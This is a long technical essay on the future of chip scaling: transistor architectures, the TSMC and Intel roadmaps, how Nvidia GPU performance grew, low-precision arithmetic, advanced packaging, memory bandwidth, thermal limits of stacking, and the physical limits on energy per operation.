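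Nanosheets are in production at all three leading chipmakers. Samsung began in 2022, and TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A followed in 2025. N2 accounted for 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC's A14 will use a second generation of nanosheets.

### Stacking one transistor on another

Logic circuits pair two kinds of transistor. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high and a p-type one when it is low, so one of the pair is always off and almost no current flows except when the circuit switches. The two normally sit side by side, and the gap between them is hard to shrink. imec has proposed putting an insulating wall in the gap so that they can be placed closer together, a design it calls the forksheet.

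A complementary FET, or CFET, puts one transistor on top of the other, which removes the gap between them. This could at most halve the area of a cell, but the real saving will be smaller because the lower transistor needs room for its connections. Estimates mostly range from 30 to 50%. SRAM would gain less from stacking alone. Its cell has four n-type and two p-type transistors, so stacking reduces six positions to four, a saving of one third.

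A CFET is made from a stack about twice as tall as a nanosheet transistor, and the factory must etch straight down through all of it. The factory must also build the upper transistor without overheating the finished one below, and give the two transistors different gate metals within one narrow column. When the chip is running, heat from one transistor has to escape past the other.

CFETs are still in the laboratory. In December 2025 TSMC presented working test circuits with about a thousand of them. Nvidia's largest GPUs have more than 200 billion transistors, so a product of that size would need about 200 million times as many working CFETs as the test circuits. FinFETs and nanosheets both took more than a decade to get from the first devices to production. CFETs have been in development since the late 2010s, so production in the early to mid 2030s would fit that pattern.

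### Channels three atoms thick

Making the channel even thinner would reduce λ further, but silicon conducts worse as it thins. Below about 3 nm, its rough surfaces scatter electrons so strongly that the current drops sharply. Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide don't have this problem, because they form sheets three atoms (about 0.7 nm) thick with no loose bonds at the surface. Replacing a 5 nm silicon channel with one such sheet would reduce λ by a factor of about 2.7 if nothing else changed, and the gate could be shorter by the same factor.

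Insulators also don't stick evenly to the smooth surface, and metal contacts pass current into it poorly. The best materials for n-type and p-type transistors differ, so a factory would have to grow two films, each almost free of defects, across wafers 300 mm wide. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai described a working 32-bit processor with 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. Its transistors were far larger than those on a modern chip, and it ran at kilohertz speeds, around a million times slower than a commercial processor.

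Shortening the gate also saves limited space, because the gate takes up only about a third of the pitch, the distance from one transistor to the next. Insulating spacers and a metal contact fill the rest. If the gate shrank from 15 nm to 5 nm on a 45 nm pitch and nothing else changed, the pitch would fall to 35 nm and density would rise by less than 30%. A larger gain would require smaller contacts, which have higher resistance.

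### Moving the power wires to the back

On most chips, the wires that carry power share the front of the wafer with the wires that carry signals. Power enters at the top and passes down through all the wiring layers, the lowest of which are extremely thin. A chip that uses 700 watts at 0.7 volts draws 1,000 amperes, so a resistance of only 50 millionths of an ohm lowers the voltage by 0.05 volts, or 7%. The designer has to raise the supply voltage to compensate, which wastes power.

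Backside power delivery puts the power wires under the transistors. The factory completes the front of the wafer, bonds it face down to a second wafer, grinds away almost all of the original silicon, and then builds thick power wires on the exposed back. Less voltage is lost on the way to the transistors, and the space freed on the front lets designers make cells smaller.

Grinding and bonding distort the wafer slightly, so the factory has to correct for this when it lines up patterns on the back with transistors on the front. Grinding also removes silicon that would have helped spread heat away from hot spots. Engineers can no longer look at the transistors through the back to find faults.

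Intel's 18A has used backside power since it entered production in 2025. TSMC will introduce its version, Super Power Rail, in A16, which is otherwise the same as N2P, its improved 2 nm process. IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that A16 takes extra design work and mainly benefits large chips that use a lot of power, which for now are AI chips. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer and will use A16 for its Feynman GPUs.

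### Designing cells and process together

Design-technology co-optimisation shrinks cells by reducing the number of wires that must cross them. Going from six wires to five makes a cell a sixth shorter and raises density by 20%, about as much as TSMC promises for its next generation. Engineers might do this by placing a contact on top of the gate instead of beside it, which requires manufacturing precise enough to keep the contact from short-circuiting with neighbouring parts.

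TSMC also lets designers mix short cells, which save space and power, with taller, faster ones. TSMC (2025) describes a more flexible version for A14, called NanoFlex Pro. Co-optimisation can also improve an existing process. According to TSMC (2026), N2U, a refinement of N2P planned for 2028, will have 2 to 3% denser logic and use 8 to 10% less power at the same speed.

These savings run out sooner than those from finer printing. Designers can cut a cell from five wires to four, and perhaps to three if they move the power wires to the back of the chip, but the cell still needs wires for its inputs and output. N2U's small gains suggest that TSMC has already used most of the gains its 2 nm process allows.

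### The roadmaps of TSMC, Intel and imec

TSMC updated its roadmap at a meeting in Munich in November 2026. A designer can get either the full speed gain or the full power saving that TSMC lists, or some of each.

| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | 1.15× |
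| A16 | About the start of 2027 | N2P | up to +10% | up to −20% | up to 1.10× |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | almost 1.2× |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | gain not stated | gain not stated | 1.06× |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 | gain not stated | gain not stated | gain not stated |

A13 is A14 printed at 97% of its length and width, so chips take up about 6% less area. A12 is A14 with backside power. Until A12 arrives, designers of AI chips will have to choose between backside power in A16 and the newer transistors in A14.

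TSMC's A16 process is arriving later than first planned. In October 2025 the company still expected volume production in the second half of 2026, 魏 reported for a Taiwanese financial news site. Design & Reuse's *TSMC outlines advanced process roadmap through 2029* now gives 2027 as the launch date. TSMC says the process was ready in 2026 and the timing follows its customers' product plans, according to IT之家. Production should start around the end of the year, with the first chips appearing about a year later.

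A14 looks likely to arrive on time. TSMC told investors in July that a test chip had reached a yield of close to 90% on a 256-megabit block of SRAM. In November it released version 0.9 of the design kit. Shilov (2026), in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*, takes this as a sign that the process is generally ready for customers to design chips. Elektronikpraxis' *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) reports that A14's SRAM will deliver 38% more bandwidth per unit of area than N2P's, which matters for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. Compared with N2P rather than N2, however, A14 is only 14% faster or 23% more power-efficient.

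The density gains are small. A13 will arrive roughly four years after N2 and be about 1.27 times as dense (1.2 × 1.06). At that rate, density takes more than eleven years to double.

Energy efficiency improves faster. TSMC expects A12 to be 2.3 times as efficient as N3P, which entered production in late 2024, according to IT之家. Over about five years, that is a gain of 18% a year. AI hardware has been getting roughly 40% more efficient each year, so if A12 meets its target, better transistors and power wiring would provide about half of that. The rest has to come from packaging, number formats and chip design.

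Intel combined nanosheets and backside power in a single generation, while TSMC is introducing them separately. Intel has been preparing High-NA for its next process, 14A, which will be followed by 10A. When Intel presented 14A in 2025, it promised 1.3 times the density of 18A. That would be a slightly larger increase than TSMC's from N2 to A14, although Intel's logic is less dense to begin with.

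imec's roadmap covers research and commits no factory to a date. Its generations after A14 are A10, A7, A5, A3 and A2, about two years apart. High-NA printing starts at A14 and continues to about A5, CFETs replace nanosheets at A7, and two-dimensional channels arrive around A2. TSMC has already departed from it by planning A14 and both its successors without High-NA. It can do so because multiple patterning still works at those sizes.

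### How many generations have a technique behind them

Counting A14, six more generations have at least a named technique. The first two seem close to certain, the next two likely, and the last two speculative. A14 is close to production. A10 could combine nanosheets, backside power and High-NA printing, all of which Intel already uses in factories. A7 and A5 depend on CFETs, which work in small circuits and face no known physical obstacle, but nobody has manufactured them in volume. A3 would need smaller CFETs, probably with several High-NA exposures per layer. A2 relies on two-dimensional materials whose basic problems remain unsolved.

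TSMC now takes about three years per generation. N3 entered production in late 2022, N2 in late 2025, and A14 will follow in 2028. If that pace continued, A2 would arrive in about 2043. With imec's spacing of two years between generations, it would arrive in the late 2030s, but no manufacturer has kept to a two-year schedule recently.

Even if all six generations arrive, the total gain in density would be modest. If the switch to CFETs at A7 raises density by a factor of 1.5 and each of the other five steps raises it by 1.2, logic would be 1.5 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 3.7 times as dense as on N2. If CFETs delivered their full theoretical doubling, the factor would be about 5. Computing capacity sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. Either density gain, spread over more than a decade, would equal less than two years of growth at that pace.

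For growth to 2030, the difference is smaller still. Only A14 and its two variants can add density by then, and growing 2.5 times a year for four years would require a 39-fold increase. Nearly all of that increase will have to come from making more chips, putting more silicon in each package and getting more arithmetic out of each transistor.

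## More computing per chip without denser transistors

From 2020 to 2026, transistor density in Nvidia's AI chips rose about threefold, while their peak arithmetic rate rose more than a hundredfold. Most of the difference came from putting more silicon in each package, building circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and representing numbers with fewer bits. Designers can repeat only some of these gains. Supplying the extra multipliers with data and removing their heat are also getting harder.

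### From the A100 to Rubin

The A100 does 312 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the format NVIDIA (2020) recommended for the fastest training. According to NVIDIA's specifications for its Vera Rubin system, Rubin does 35,000 trillion FLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, 112 times as many. Rubin has 6.2 times as many transistors, so the remaining factor of 18 came from doing more arithmetic with each transistor.

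Part of that factor of 18 came from circuit design and part from shorter numbers, but the split depends on the number format used for the comparison. Rubin is 12.8 times as fast as the A100 on 16-bit numbers. It is 28 times as fast on 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, because Nvidia devoted more of the new circuitry to those shorter formats. The factors in each column below multiply to the total.

| Source of the gain | Comparing 16-bit rates | Comparing 4-bit rates |
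|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | up to 3.2 | up to 3.2 |
| Silicon area | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic per transistor, same format | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 8.75 | 4 |
| Total | 112 | 112 |

Either way, density supplied at most 1.7 of the 6.8 doublings and area about one.

Nvidia also quotes a higher rate for Rubin, 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, which depends on the chip skipping some multiplications by zero. The fivefold gain over Blackwell comes from comparing this rate with Blackwell's ordinary rate of about 10,000 trillion FLOP/s. Without skipping on either chip, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast.

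### Circuits that multiply blocks of numbers

Before an ordinary processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and then fetch the numbers. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally (2024), puts this overhead at 30 picojoules, 20 times the energy of the 16-bit multiplication and addition that follow. Nvidia's tensor cores spread the overhead over many multiplications, because one instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and the circuit uses each number several times. For blocks of 8-bit numbers, the overhead falls to 16% of the energy used for arithmetic.

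Removing that last 16% would save only about a seventh of the total, so little of this gain is left. Designers can still build more tensor cores or larger ones. Rubin has 896 tensor cores, compared with 432 in the A100, and each of Rubin's does more than 13 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. But larger tensor cores need more transistors, power and data.

Dally has also broken down the roughly 5,000-fold rise in Nvidia's fastest rate on one GPU over a longer period, the 12 years to 2024. He attributes a factor of 32 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 3 to better manufacturing, 2 to larger dies and 2 to skipping zeros. The split is rough, because transistors per GPU rose about 29-fold over those years, far more than the factor of 6 he gives to manufacturing and die size together. The factor for complex instructions must therefore include some of the gain from the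 extra transistors.

Skipping zeros also provides only a one-time gain. If two of every four neighbouring numbers in a matrix are zero, the A100 and later GPUs can skip them and double their calculation rate. Developers can give a trained model this pattern by setting half its weights (the adjustable numbers) to zero and briefly retraining it. NVIDIA found almost no loss of accuracy when running such models, but described using this method to speed up training as an open research problem. NVIDIA explains in *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* that Rubin can also skip zeros in attention, the step in which a model compares different parts of its input.

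### Shorter numbers

Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes n² one-digit products, so circuits that multiply shorter numbers can be much smaller. One common 16-bit format has 11 significant binary digits and needs 121 products, while Nvidia's 4-bit format has two and needs four. The number of calculations a chip can do per second rises by less than this 30-fold difference because the wires and the circuits that add up the results don't shrink as much.

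A number in this 4-bit format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. Nvidia's NVFP4 format therefore gives every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 12, the scale factor is 2 and the chip stores 12 as 6. A 5 in the same block would become 2.5, which the format can't represent, so the chip rounds it to 2 or 3 and later reads it back as 4 or 6.

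Errors like this can build up during training. Nvidia's researchers describe several remedies in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). One is to round numbers up or down at random when calculating corrections to the model, with odds that make the average correct. The researchers trained a 4-bit model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 1% of the loss in an 8-bit run for most of the training and ended slightly more than 1.5% above it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit one 62.62%.

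Neither this recipe nor later ones use 4 bits throughout. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several methods. When they used 4 bits in every layer of a model with 8 billion weights, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, the model finished a trillion-token run with a loss less than 1.2% higher than in a full 16-bit run. In their tests, weaker methods often looked better at first and the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests are poor evidence that a format is safe for a large run.

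Keeping 15% of the arithmetic at 16 bits reduces the speed by much more than 15%. If Rubin did that share at its 16-bit rate of 4,000 trillion FLOP/s and the rest at its 4-bit rate of 35,000 trillion, the average would be 1 / (0.15/4,000 + 0.85/35,000) ≈ 16,200 trillion. That is slightly slower than the 17,500 trillion it would reach using 8 bits for everything. If the sensitive layers can use 8 bits, an alternative Nvidia's researchers suggest, the average would be about 30,400 trillion, or 1.7 times the 8-bit rate.

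After the move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, at most two halvings are left, to 2 bits (four possible values) and then to 1 bit (two). *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) found that for a fixed amount of memory, a model does better with more weights of fewer bits each, down to the lowest precision at which training is stable. That result covers only the weights. To speed up the arithmetic as well, developers would have to shorten the numbers that the weights multiply, which is harder.

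Higher density and larger area are the only gains in the table that designers can clearly repeat, and density now rises by about 20% per generation.

### Beyond the largest printable die

A single exposure can cover at most 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm², which engineers call the reticle limit. Nvidia's large dies have been close to this limit since before the A100. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. With an average of one defect per 10 cm², about 90% of 100 mm² dies would be free of defects, but only 45% of 800 mm² dies would be. Chipmakers therefore build in spare processing units. The A100's die has 128, and Nvidia sells it with 108 enabled.

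Manufacturers get past the limit by placing several dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Its largest interposers use small silicon bridges set in a cheaper material, so no single piece of silicon has to exceed the limit. The connections are fast enough for software to treat Rubin's two dies as one GPU.

The next table combines TSMC's plans with details from *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware). The memory figure for SoW-X, a wafer-sized package, comes from Wccftech. The areas include the memory.

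| Package | Production | Area in reticles | Area (mm²) | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS | Now | 5.5 | 4,700 | up to 12 |
| CoWoS | 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 | 12 |
| CoWoS | 2028 | 14 | 12,000 | 20 |
| CoWoS | 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,000 | 24 |
| SoW-X | 2029 | 40 | 34,000 | 60 |

The 5.5-reticle version has yields above 98%, according to TrendForce (2026). TSMC expects a package in 2029 to hold 48 times as many compute transistors as one in 2024. This compares 24 dies on A14 with two on TSMC's 7 nm process, which is a low starting point because Nvidia was already using a newer process in 2024. The gain over Rubin's two dies would be about 12 × 1.15 × 1.2 ≈ 17 times. The plan also stacks the dies in pairs, so if the lower die in each pair holds only cache, as in many current designs, the gain in computing would be about 8 times.

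Actual products may be smaller than TSMC's packages allow. Nvidia's cancelled four-die package would have had 16 memory stacks and been hard to cool and manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*. TSMC's SoW-X was originally due in 2027.

Larger packages let data travel between dies over shorter, faster wires, but they don't reduce the silicon each die needs. One package with eight dies uses as much of a wafer as four packages with two dies each. Manufacturers can repeat this gain, but it raises the world's total compute only if factories also produce more wafers.

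Cerebras, an American company, goes furthest by leaving most of the wafer uncut as a single chip. Its WSE-3 of 2024 covers 46,225 mm² and has 4 trillion transistors. The factory prints the same pattern many times and adds wires across the gaps between the copies, and the chip routes data around defective parts. The chip keeps data in 44 gigabytes (GB) of on-chip SRAM, which is very fast but holds less than a sixth as much as the memory in a Rubin package. Without larger wafers, a single piece of silicon can't exceed the area of a 300 mm wafer, which is about 70,700 mm², or 44 times the area of Rubin's two compute dies.

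### The memory wall

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a job does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate how high it must be to keep an H100 busy. The chip does about 10¹⁵ 8-bit multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second, each one multiplication and one addition. Its memory moves 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), so the job must do 10¹⁵ / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 299 MACs per byte.

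Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ MACs. If each number takes up one byte and the cache works perfectly, the chip reads each input matrix once and writes the result once, moving 3n² bytes. The intensity is therefore n/3 MACs per byte, which reaches 299 when n is about 896. If n were a third as large, the multipliers would be idle two-thirds of the time.

| GPU | 8-bit MACs per second (10¹⁵) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | MACs needed per byte | Side of square matrix |
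|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 | 1.56 | 201 | 602 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 299 | 896 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 8 | 313 | 938 |
| Rubin | 8.75 | 19.2–22 | 398–456 | 1,190–1,370 |

Rubin's figures are ranges because NVIDIA's specifications list a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, while its description of the architecture gives a peak of 22 TB/s. From the A100 to Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic became 28 times as fast, but memory became only 12 to 14 times as fast. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. The gap is even wider with 4-bit inputs, because the results usually still have 16 bits or more. With those inputs, matrices must be about 2,400 to 2,700 wide to keep Rubin's arithmetic units busy.

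Large training runs can usually provide such matrices, at least until developers split the work among too many chips. Generating text requires much more memory traffic per calculation, because a model produces one token at a time, and for a single user the chip reads each weight to do just one MAC. With 8-bit weights, that would use about 0.25% of Rubin's peak rate. Operators raise this by serving hundreds of users at once, so that the chip uses each weight hundreds of times per read. But the chip still has to read the stored context of each user's conversation separately, so faster memory helps text generation more than faster arithmetic does.

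### Stacked memory and the DRAM capacitor

HBM is a stack of DRAM dies with vertical wires running through them. It sits next to the processor on the interposer, close enough for each stack to have more than a thousand data wires. HBM4 doubled that number to 2,048. The HBM4E figure comes from a preview by the memory maker SK Hynix, mentioned in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026).

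| Generation | Used in | Stacks per GPU | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Capacity per stack (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | A100 | 5 | 0.31 | 8 |
| HBM3 | H100 | 5 | 0.67 | 16 |
| HBM3E | B200 | 8 | 1.0 | 24 |
| HBM4 | Rubin | 8 | 2.4–2.75 | 36 |
| HBM4E | Announced | – | 4.0 | 48 |

Bandwidth should keep growing for some years. TSMC expects a package with 24 stacks of HBM5E in 2029 to have 34 times the bandwidth of one with eight stacks of HBM3, so each stack would have about 11 times the bandwidth. But memory stacks need space along the edges of the compute dies. Doubling the length and width of the compute area makes room for four times as many multipliers but only doubles the edge available for memory.

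Cost can also limit memory capacity. Wang (2026) reports in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* that Nvidia has cut the planned stacks from 12 layers to eight, which reduces capacity by a third if the DRAM dies stay the same.

Capacity is harder to increase than bandwidth because the DRAM cell has almost stopped shrinking. Each cell stores a bit as charge in a capacitor connected to a single transistor. To read the bit, the chip connects the capacitor to a long wire and detects a small change in the wire's voltage. Suppose the capacitor has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads, the wire has 30, and their voltages differ by 0.5 volts. The wire's voltage then changes by 0.5 × 10/(10 + 30) = 0.125 volts. Halving the cell's capacitance reduces the change to about 0.07 volts, which is easier to confuse with noise, and makes the charge leak away sooner.

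Manufacturers therefore must keep the capacitance roughly constant as the cell shrinks. They make the capacitor a tall cylinder, whose capacitance depends on its diameter times its height. Halving the footprint reduces the diameter by a factor of 1.4, so the height must rise by the same factor, and the cylinder becomes twice as slender. The cylinders are already dozens of times taller than they are wide, and taller ones are difficult to etch and tend to lean against each other. A thinner insulator would also raise the capacitance, but more charge would leak through it.

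Monolithic 3D DRAM would avoid this by laying the capacitors on their sides and building many layers of cells on one wafer. HBM also has layers, but a factory has to make each one as a separate die. In monolithic 3D DRAM, one round of printing and etching would shape many layers together, so density could rise with the number of layers even if the cells stayed the same size. Flash memory made this change in the 2010s and now has more than 300 layers.

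DRAM is harder to build in layers than flash memory because its transistors need better silicon, and a capacitor on its side takes up more of the wafer than an upright one. If each cell took ten times the area, ten layers would only match today's density. No manufacturer mass-produces 3D DRAM yet. New kinds of memory often fail commercially, as Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint did, but 3D DRAM has better prospects than most because it stores bits in the same way as existing DRAM and uses manufacturing methods from flash. It would mainly add capacity, because bandwidth would still depend on the wires to the processor.

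### Heat in stacked logic

Manufacturers can also stack processors. They polish two dies flat and press them together so that copper pads on one fuse with pads on the other, which allows far more connections than an interposer. Engineers call this face-to-face bonding when the dies' wiring sides meet. TSMC plans to offer A14 dies bonded to other A14 dies in 2029. Since a stack could in principle have hundreds of layers, some people expect stacking to increase a chip's computing power by orders of magnitude.

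The difficulty is heat. Suppose each of N layers produces q watts per cm², and all of it leaves through a cold plate on top. The heat from the lowest layer has to cross every boundary above it, so the boundaries near the top carry the heat of almost the whole stack. The lowest layer is then hotter than the coolant by

temperature rise = q × (N × R + r × N(N − 1)/2)

where R is the thermal resistance between the top layer and the coolant, and r is the resistance of each boundary between layers. For tall stacks the second term dominates, and the temperature rises with the square of the number of layers. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) uses a similar rule, in which temperature depends on the square of the distance that heat has to travel.

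The table uses illustrative values of 0.3 °C per W/cm² for R and 0.05 for r. The coolant enters at 45 °C, as in Rubin's racks, and the transistors may reach 105 °C.

| Layers | Maximum power per layer (W/cm²) | Maximum total power (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 92 | 185 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 | 11 | 114 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 22 |

Each added layer lowers the total power the stack can use. An H100 averages about 86 W/cm², so two such layers would just fit within the limit, but four would not. Running the layers more slowly at a lower voltage helps, because the energy per operation is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Four layers at 0.5 volts and 40% of full speed would do about 1.6 times as much work as one layer at 0.7 volts using the full 200 W/cm².

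Overheating is a bigger problem in real stacks than in this example because heat is uneven. Factories grind stacked dies very thin, and thin silicon spreads heat sideways poorly. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025) found that thinned layers were about 50 °C hotter at a hot spot than thick ones with the same power density. Designers can avoid placing the busiest circuits directly above one another, but this helps less in AI chips because almost all of their circuits are busy.

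Memory produces less heat than logic, so it is easier to stack, but it also tolerates less heat. Putting DRAM directly on a processor would allow far more wires between them than fit along the processor's edge. In a simulation of such a stack in *Tasa* (2025), the processor reached 362 °C and the DRAM at least 355 °C. DRAM has to stay below 95 °C, so *A3D-MoE* (2025) limits the power of the whole stack.

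Nvidia plans to stack GPU dies in its Feynman generation, due in 2028. According to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*, the package could use more than 2,000 watts, and no manufacturer has yet found a way to cool the lower dies in mass-produced chips. Existing products such as AMD's desktop processors mostly stack cache, which stays fairly cool.

Liquid flowing through channels between the layers would remove heat from each one directly, so temperature would no longer rise with the square of the height. The channels would take up space and get in the way of the vertical wires, and so far this kind of cooling works only in laboratories. With cooling from the top alone, stacking could perhaps double a chip's computing power. Running 100 layers at the H100's speed would require each operation to use about 400 times less energy.

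## The least energy and space a computation needs

Running 100 layers of logic at full speed would require a 400-fold cut in the energy of each operation, and no law of physics rules that out. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but AI chips use millions of times that much for each operation. Silicon transistors have much tighter limits because they need a certain voltage to switch off, the wires between them take energy to charge, and electrons leak through barriers a few nanometres thick.

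### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, this means that they receive heat of at least

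kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at 300 kelvin, or 27 °C. Physicists first measured this heat in 2012, and in 2016 a team flipped a tiny magnetic bit for about 1.5 times the limit. Faster erasure costs more, so only a very slow process can come close to the minimum.

Cooling lowers the limit, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as this saves. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that works at −269 °C and uses an estimated five times the minimum energy at that temperature, where the limit is 72 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would need 71 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the bit to a warm room, which would bring the total to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need several times more work than perfect ones.

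Physics in general leaves even more room to shrink components. Researchers have stored a bit in a single atom, while each transistor on an H100 takes up about 10,000 nm² of the die, enough area for tens of thousands of silicon atoms in a single layer.

### What an operation costs today

Nvidia first announced its Rubin GPU at 1,800 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* puts the final figure at 2,300 watts. Dividing this by Rubin's peak rate on 4-bit numbers gives the energy per operation:

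2,300 / (35 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 66 femtojoules (fJ)

NVIDIA also says a 100 MW site can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 71 fJ per operation including the site's other equipment. Rubin's 66 fJ is 23 million times the Landauer limit. Closing that gap would take 50 years of 40% annual efficiency gains, but silicon chips can't close most of it.

One reason is that a single operation involves many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during one operation. Real chips need many more for control and moving data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800.

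Each switch also needs a margin over thermal noise. The chance that heat will push a switch over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT), so a barrier equal to the Landauer limit would fail about half the time. A hundred billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, switch about 3 × 10²⁷ times in a year. To keep the expected number of errors in that year below one, E must be at least kT × ln(3 × 10²⁷), or about 63 kT, which is about 90 times the Landauer limit.

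Wires can use more energy than the switches they connect. Charging and discharging a wire turns CV² of energy into heat, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. A micrometre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads, which hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. At 0.7 volts, a wire one millimetre long uses 200 × 0.49 = 98 femtojoules, more than a whole 4-bit operation uses on Rubin. Chips can do arithmetic with less energy only because they use each number many times and most of their wires are far shorter.

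### The voltage needed to switch off

Since energy depends on the square of the voltage, lowering the voltage would save the most. But the transistor must still switch off, and heat limits how sharply it can do so. Electrons in the source have a range of energies, and some have enough to cross the barrier in the channel. Their share falls by a factor of ten each time the barrier rises by kT ln 10. To raise the barrier that much, the gate voltage has to change by at least

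(kT/e) × ln 10 = 25.9 × 2.303 ≈ 60 millivolts

where e is the charge of an electron. Even a perfect gate can't improve on this at room temperature if the current has to flow over a barrier. Transistors that let electrons tunnel through the barrier instead have done better in laboratories, but they carry too little current to replace ordinary ones.

In theory, logic can work at 36 millivolts, but a transistor would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off. Ho and colleagues cite studies of real circuits in which about 0.2 volts used the least energy. Below that, the circuits ran so slowly that they leaked more energy than the lower voltage saved. Another estimate they cite puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 to keep leakage low and 0.3 to drive enough current. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve the energy of each switch, and lowering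 it to 0.2 volts would cut that energy by a factor of 12.

### Tunnelling through thin barriers

An electron behaves partly like a wave, and the wave extends a short way into a barrier that the electron lacks the energy to cross. If the barrier is thin enough, the electron sometimes ends up on the other side. The probability is roughly

e^(−2d√(2mφ)/ħ)

where d is the barrier's thickness, φ its height, m the effective mass of the electron in the material and ħ the reduced Planck constant. Because d is in the exponent, small changes matter a great deal. In the silicon dioxide insulators of the early 2000s, making the layer 0.2 nm thinner, about the width of one atom, increased leakage roughly tenfold. Chipmakers stopped at about 1.2 nm. They then switched to insulators based on hafnium, which can be thicker and still let the gate control the channel equally well.

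Electrons can also tunnel along the channel from source to drain. With a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts and an effective mass one-fifth that of a free electron, both plausible for silicon, the probability of tunnelling is about 5 in 10 million for a barrier 5 nm long. A similar share of electrons have enough thermal energy to go over the barrier. Each nanometre removed from the barrier's length multiplies the tunnelling probability by about 18, so at 3 nm it would be about 300 times greater and the transistor would no longer switch off properly.

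In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin cited a 2015 estimate, based on thermal noise, that silicon gates can't be shorter than 4 to 5 nm, and expected the industry to reach that limit by 2030. That date now looks too early, because gates are still roughly 15 nm long and shrinking slowly. Other materials could allow shorter gates. Electrons tunnel less in molybdenum disulfide than in silicon because their effective mass is larger, and a team at Tsinghua University has used the material to make a single transistor with a gate 0.34 nm long.

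### Dark silicon

Since the end of Dennard scaling, transistors have usually shrunk faster than their energy use has fallen. If density doubles and each switch uses 25% less energy, running every transistor at full speed takes 1.5 times as much power in the same area. If the chip's power can't rise, a third of its transistors must stay off at any moment, or all of them must run more slowly. Engineers call the inactive part "dark silicon" and often fill it with specialised circuits that don't all run at once, such as separate units for 4-bit AI arithmetic and 64-bit scientific calculations.

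TSMC's coming A14 process should not make this worse. By the company's figures, it will use 10 to 16% less power per square millimetre than N2 at the same speed, mainly because transistor density is now rising so slowly.

### Whether density helps when energy is scarce

In 2021 the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, who had argued in an essay that Moore's law had years left, expected AI performance to grow roughly in proportion to transistor density times clock frequency. Jacob Cannell replied that energy already limited GPUs, so doubling density without improving efficiency would only double the share of dark silicon. He saw the energy needed to move data as the main constraint, more than the energy used by the switches.

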